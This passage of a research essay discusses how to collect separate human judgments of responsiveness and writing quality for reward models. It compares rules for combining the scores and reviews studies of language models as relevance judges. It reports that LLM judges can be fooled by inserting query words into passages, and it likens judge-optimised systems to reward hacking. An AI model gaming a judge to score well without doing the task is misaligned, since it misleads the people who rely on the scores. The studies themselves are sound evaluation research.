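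Highlighting doesn't suit every requirement. A program can count sentences, and a yes-or-no question can cover whether the response includes anything the user wouldn't want. Factual claims still need a separate check, since neither group would verify them.

Mismatched responses help detect inattention, but annotators catch nearly all of them. The developer should add harder controls, such as a gracious letter that omits the news, a message with the wrong number of days, and a response that repeats the request without fulfilling it. The developer could also measure the halo effect by giving different annotators polished and clumsy versions of the same response.

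### Pairs in which each response wins on one quality

The third group's choices should show how people trade responsiveness against quality. Suppose these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of

a × responsiveness gap + b × quality gap

The first two groups have measured the gaps, and the developer wants to estimate the weights a and b. The table compares two possible sets of weights, one with more weight on responsiveness and one with more on quality. A positive number means the first response in the pair scored higher.

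| Pair | Responsiveness gap | Quality gap | Reward gap if a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | Reward gap if a = 0.4, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| 2 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.32 |

In the first three pairs, one response is better on both qualities. The two sets of weights predict the same reward gaps, and therefore the same choice proportions, so labels on these pairs cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. Pairs 4 and 5 are crossed, meaning that one response is more responsive and the other is better written, and the two sets of weights predict different winners.

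The match in the first three rows is exact because the responsiveness gap is always 1.5 times the quality gap. In real data the ratio varies, so the strength of people's preferences would reveal something about the weights even without crossed pairs, but estimating the weights this way would take many more labels. In ordinary linear regression, if the two gaps have a correlation of 0.9, estimating each weight takes 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about five, times as many observations as it would if the gaps were uncorrelated. The increase should be roughly similar in a Bradley-Terry model.

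Search researchers have met the same problem. In *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (2021), Maistro, Chaves Lima and colleagues note that one document is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect. If one document is more relevant and the other more correct, they call the two "not comparable", and the right order may depend on the purpose. For AI responses, the developer can ask people which response they prefer.

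Crossed pairs, in which one response is more responsive and the other has better general quality, may be rare in ordinary data because a capable model tends to be better at both. A developer can make more of them by worsening the prose of a responsive answer or by removing a required part from a polished one. LLMBar's method of using a well-written answer to a similar request also works. Some pairs should come from the policy, since edited responses may contain flaws that the policy would never produce.

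Annotators' scores contain errors, so some pairs will look naturally crossed by chance. If the developer uses the same scores to select the pairs and to estimate the weights, the gaps will seem larger than they are. New annotators should score the selected pairs again.

The sample also needs pairs in which both responses fail the request but one is much better written. If people care less about the difference in quality in these pairs than in others, responsiveness acts as a gate, as in Boyce's scheme. If they care just as much, a weighted sum describes their judgments better. Since the right balance varies with the request, each main type of request needs its own crossed pairs.

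### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose response A scores 0.3 for responsiveness and 0.9 for quality, while response B scores 0.9 and 0.5. The rule for combining the two scores can determine which response ranks higher.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Weights of 0.25 for responsiveness and 0.75 for quality | 0.75 | 0.60 | A |
| Product of the two scores | 0.27 | 0.45 | B |
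| Quality, if responsiveness is at least 0.5 | Excluded | 0.50 | B |
| Straight-line distance from a perfect response (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.51 | B |
| Larger of the two shortfalls (lower is better) | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |

With a weighted average, A wins whenever responsiveness is weighted below 0.4. The last two rules come from Maistro and colleagues, who rank documents by how far they fall short of the best possible label in every respect. The strictest version counts only the larger shortfall, so a response can't improve its score by getting better at the quality where it is already stronger.

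Lioma and colleagues list eight properties that a combined measure of relevance and credibility should have, and three of them carry over well to responsiveness and quality. If two responses are equally responsive, quality should decide between them. A flaw in quality should lower the score of a responsive answer more than that of an unresponsive one. The developer should be able to adjust the balance between responsiveness and quality. A weighted sum has the first and third properties but lacks the second, because an extra point of quality adds the same amount to the score whether or not the answer is responsive.

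A product has the second property. *A Blueprint of IR Evaluation Integrating Task and User Characteristics* (Jarvelin and Sormunen, 2023) proposes a search measure that multiplies a document's relevance by scores between 0 and 1 for attributes such as readability and trustworthiness. In one example, attribute scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 reduce a document's value from 4 points to about 2.3.

But simply multiplying the two scores gives responsiveness no priority. If the clumsy message to the landlord scored 1 for responsiveness and 0.2 for quality, its product would be 0.20. A polished letter that scored 0.25 and 0.9 would rank higher, at 0.225. One remedy is to limit how much poor writing can lower the result, for example by converting quality to a scale from 0.5 to 1. The message would then get 0.60 and the letter about 0.24.

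A threshold reliably excludes the letter, but responsiveness scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can lead to very different rewards, even though annotators' errors could easily explain the gap. It also gives the policy no guidance when all its responses fall below the threshold, because a near miss gets no more reward than an irrelevant answer. A developer could instead always reward responsiveness and add the quality score only above the threshold. Response A would then get 0.3 and response B would get 1.4, and the policy could still increase its reward by making A more responsive.

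Multiplying scores or setting thresholds on them requires a fixed zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 1 to the responsiveness scores of A and B leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the products become 1.17 and 0.95, so A now wins. The share of the request's parts that a response meets does have a fixed zero, which is a reason to have annotators check each response against the request instead of only asking which of two is more responsive.

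Comparisons also can't record that both responses failed. Two of Lioma and colleagues' measures had this weakness. Maistro and colleagues note that a search system could get the best possible score on them without finding any relevant or credible documents. This could happen because the measures depended only on whether the documents were in the right order, and equally bad documents can't be in the wrong order.

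Whatever rule the developer uses to combine the two scores, they should apply it to each response before averaging. Suppose half of a policy's responses score 1 for responsiveness and 0 for quality, and the other half score the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25, even though the product for every individual response is 0.

### Language models as judges of responsiveness

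Checking every response against a list is slow, so developers will be tempted to have language models do it. Researchers who study search have tested models on a similar task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a query.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine models with NIST's assessors on 4,222 passages. The best models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies. But most of the larger models labelled too many passages relevant. The assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4, with a basic prompt, judged 53% relevant. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "irrelevant" labels but only 56% of its "relevant" ones.

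The wrongly accepted passages tended to contain more of the query's words. To test whether these words caused the errors, the researchers inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. GPT-4 with the basic prompt labelled about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". The newer GPT-4o mostly avoided this error, but the models generally made more mistakes when the query appeared in a real passage on a different subject than when it appeared among random words.

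The result is a concern for a responsiveness score because the polished letter also contains many of the right words. Alaofi and colleagues note that matching words influence people too, so the developer should give both kinds of judge control responses that repeat the request.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested separately how matching words and matching meaning affect the grades given by four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took passages that both people and the models had judged irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, another mentioned the words without answering, and a third repeated the query. When the added sentence was only the query, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust.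 Passages rarely got the top grade when the added sentence answered the question.

The models' confidence didn't help identify errors, because it was almost as high for wrong judgments as for right ones. Asking them to compare the same two passages twice, with the order reversed the second time, worked better. Their two answers conflicted on 24% to 45% of pairs, but when the answers agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. A developer could therefore send the pairs with conflicting answers to people to judge.

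### Do separate criteria make a model more reliable?

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had a model grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, using a separate prompt for each:

- exactness, or how precisely the passage answers the query
- topicality
- coverage, or how much of the passage discusses the query and related topics
- contextual fit, or whether it gives useful background

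A further prompt then turned the four grades into one relevance label. In another version, the researchers added up the grades, and a total of 10 to 12 earned the top label. All four criteria concern how the passage relates to the query, so the experiment tests whether splitting responsiveness into separate criteria helps, but not whether a model can separate responsiveness from good writing.

Ranking search systems by the combined labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by human labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95. The individual labels were much worse, and only 39% matched the human label exactly. The model gave one of the top two labels to 41% of the passages that people had judged completely irrelevant. When it was wrong by at least two grades, it was too lenient 92% of the time.

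A search test needs only the ranking, but a reward model learns from individual responses, so it needs better labels than these. The separate criteria also didn't clearly improve the ranking. On the main dataset, topicality alone did as well as all four criteria together, and no combination was consistently best across the datasets. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the method took more than five times as long as a single prompt.

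Asking a model to highlight the relevant text is another way to check its judgment. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested whether models were "right for the right reasons" by comparing their highlights with those of INEX's human assessors. In one of the better configurations, GPT-4.1-mini found 72% of the text the assessors had marked, and 62% of what it highlighted matched theirs. The smaller Llama 3.1 model often highlighted far too much. In one setting, it marked more than half of the document in 81% of cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered or made up a small part of a long document.

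Some of the mismatch may reflect ordinary disagreement between people, and INEX has little data on that. The highlights and the relevance verdicts came from different prompts, so the highlights don't prove why a model accepted a document. Highlights would still be useful, because an annotator can check a highlighted sentence faster than a whole response.

Saha and colleagues also report, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues, that Llama's false positives were only weakly related to word overlap with the query. Among highly ranked irrelevant documents, the correlation between Llama's relevance scores and a standard measure of overlap was 0.26 to 0.28. But search systems had already selected those documents, probably in part because they contained the query's words, which leaves less variation in overlap to explain the errors. Inserting the query's words into a passage better tests whether they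 cause errors.

Asking for an explanation doesn't fully correct leniency either. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study using Brazilian Portuguese documents, found that explanations made the rankings of search systems more stable and accurate but didn't reduce the bias in individual labels. The models in all these studies are well behind today's best, and the stronger ones were often less misled by matching words, so current error rates may be lower.

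A more accurate model still can't be the only judge of a policy trained on its scores. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows the risk of using the same judge to improve a system and to evaluate it. A GPT-4o-based judge and human assessors ranked 75 systems from a TREC track similarly (tau = 0.89), but they agreed much less on the order of the top 20 (tau = 0.51).

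They then used the judge's labels to reorder every system's results. The results improved, according to human assessors. But the judge now gave 12 systems nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, while their scores based on human labels were only 0.68 to 0.72. Among the top five systems, the judge's ranking was negatively correlated with the human one, with a tau of −0.40. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compare this kind of problem to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the task.

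A sensible compromise is to let models make the first pass. The models' negative verdicts were fairly reliable in Alaofi and colleagues' data, so people could concentrate on checking the parts of a request that a model says the response meets. The developer should also set aside some human judgments that never influence training and use them to test the policy.

### What it costs and how to tell if it is worth it

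Careful human judgment is expensive. According to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), a standard TREC track needs six expert assessors working full-time for several weeks. Jarvelin and Sormunen expect their more detailed scheme to cost more than traditional judging, especially when designing the topics. They haven't built a test collection for it, so they give no actual costs.

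Based on the rates Hosking and colleagues paid, collecting both judgments and an overall choice for a pair of AI responses would cost roughly £1.20, with 60 pence for responsiveness, 30 pence for quality and 30 pence for the overall choice. That is four times the price of the overall choice alone. The estimate excludes the narratives, the controls and any extra annotators for each judgment.

A developer could collect the usual overall choice for every pair and add the two separate judgments for only a tenth of them. This would cost an average of 39 pence per pair, 30% more than collecting the overall choice alone. The separate judgments may be enough to estimate the weights and measure the halo effect, but perhaps not to train a good responsiveness model.

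The protocol's highlighting may not stop confident or polished prose from influencing judgments of responsiveness. Annotators who can't see the request may reward a generic style that users don't want. The weights may also vary so much between requests that a reward model can't learn them from a realistic number of crossed pairs.

The cheapest test can be run before any training. For a few hundred crossed pairs, the people who made the requests and ordinary annotators would each choose between the two responses. If the requesters chose the more responsive answer 80% of the time and the annotators only 60%, ordinary preference labels would be undervaluing responsiveness. If both groups chose it equally often for each main type of request, those labels would already give responsiveness about the right weight. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be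 at most about 7 percentage points.

If the groups differ, the developer would next spend the same amount on training data for each of two reward models. One would learn from overall choices alone, and the other from a smaller set of responses with separate judgments. The developer would train a policy with each reward model, then ask people to submit new requests and choose between the two policies' answers. If people didn't prefer the answers from the policy trained on separate judgments, and those answers met no more of their requirements, collecting separate judgments would not be worth the money.
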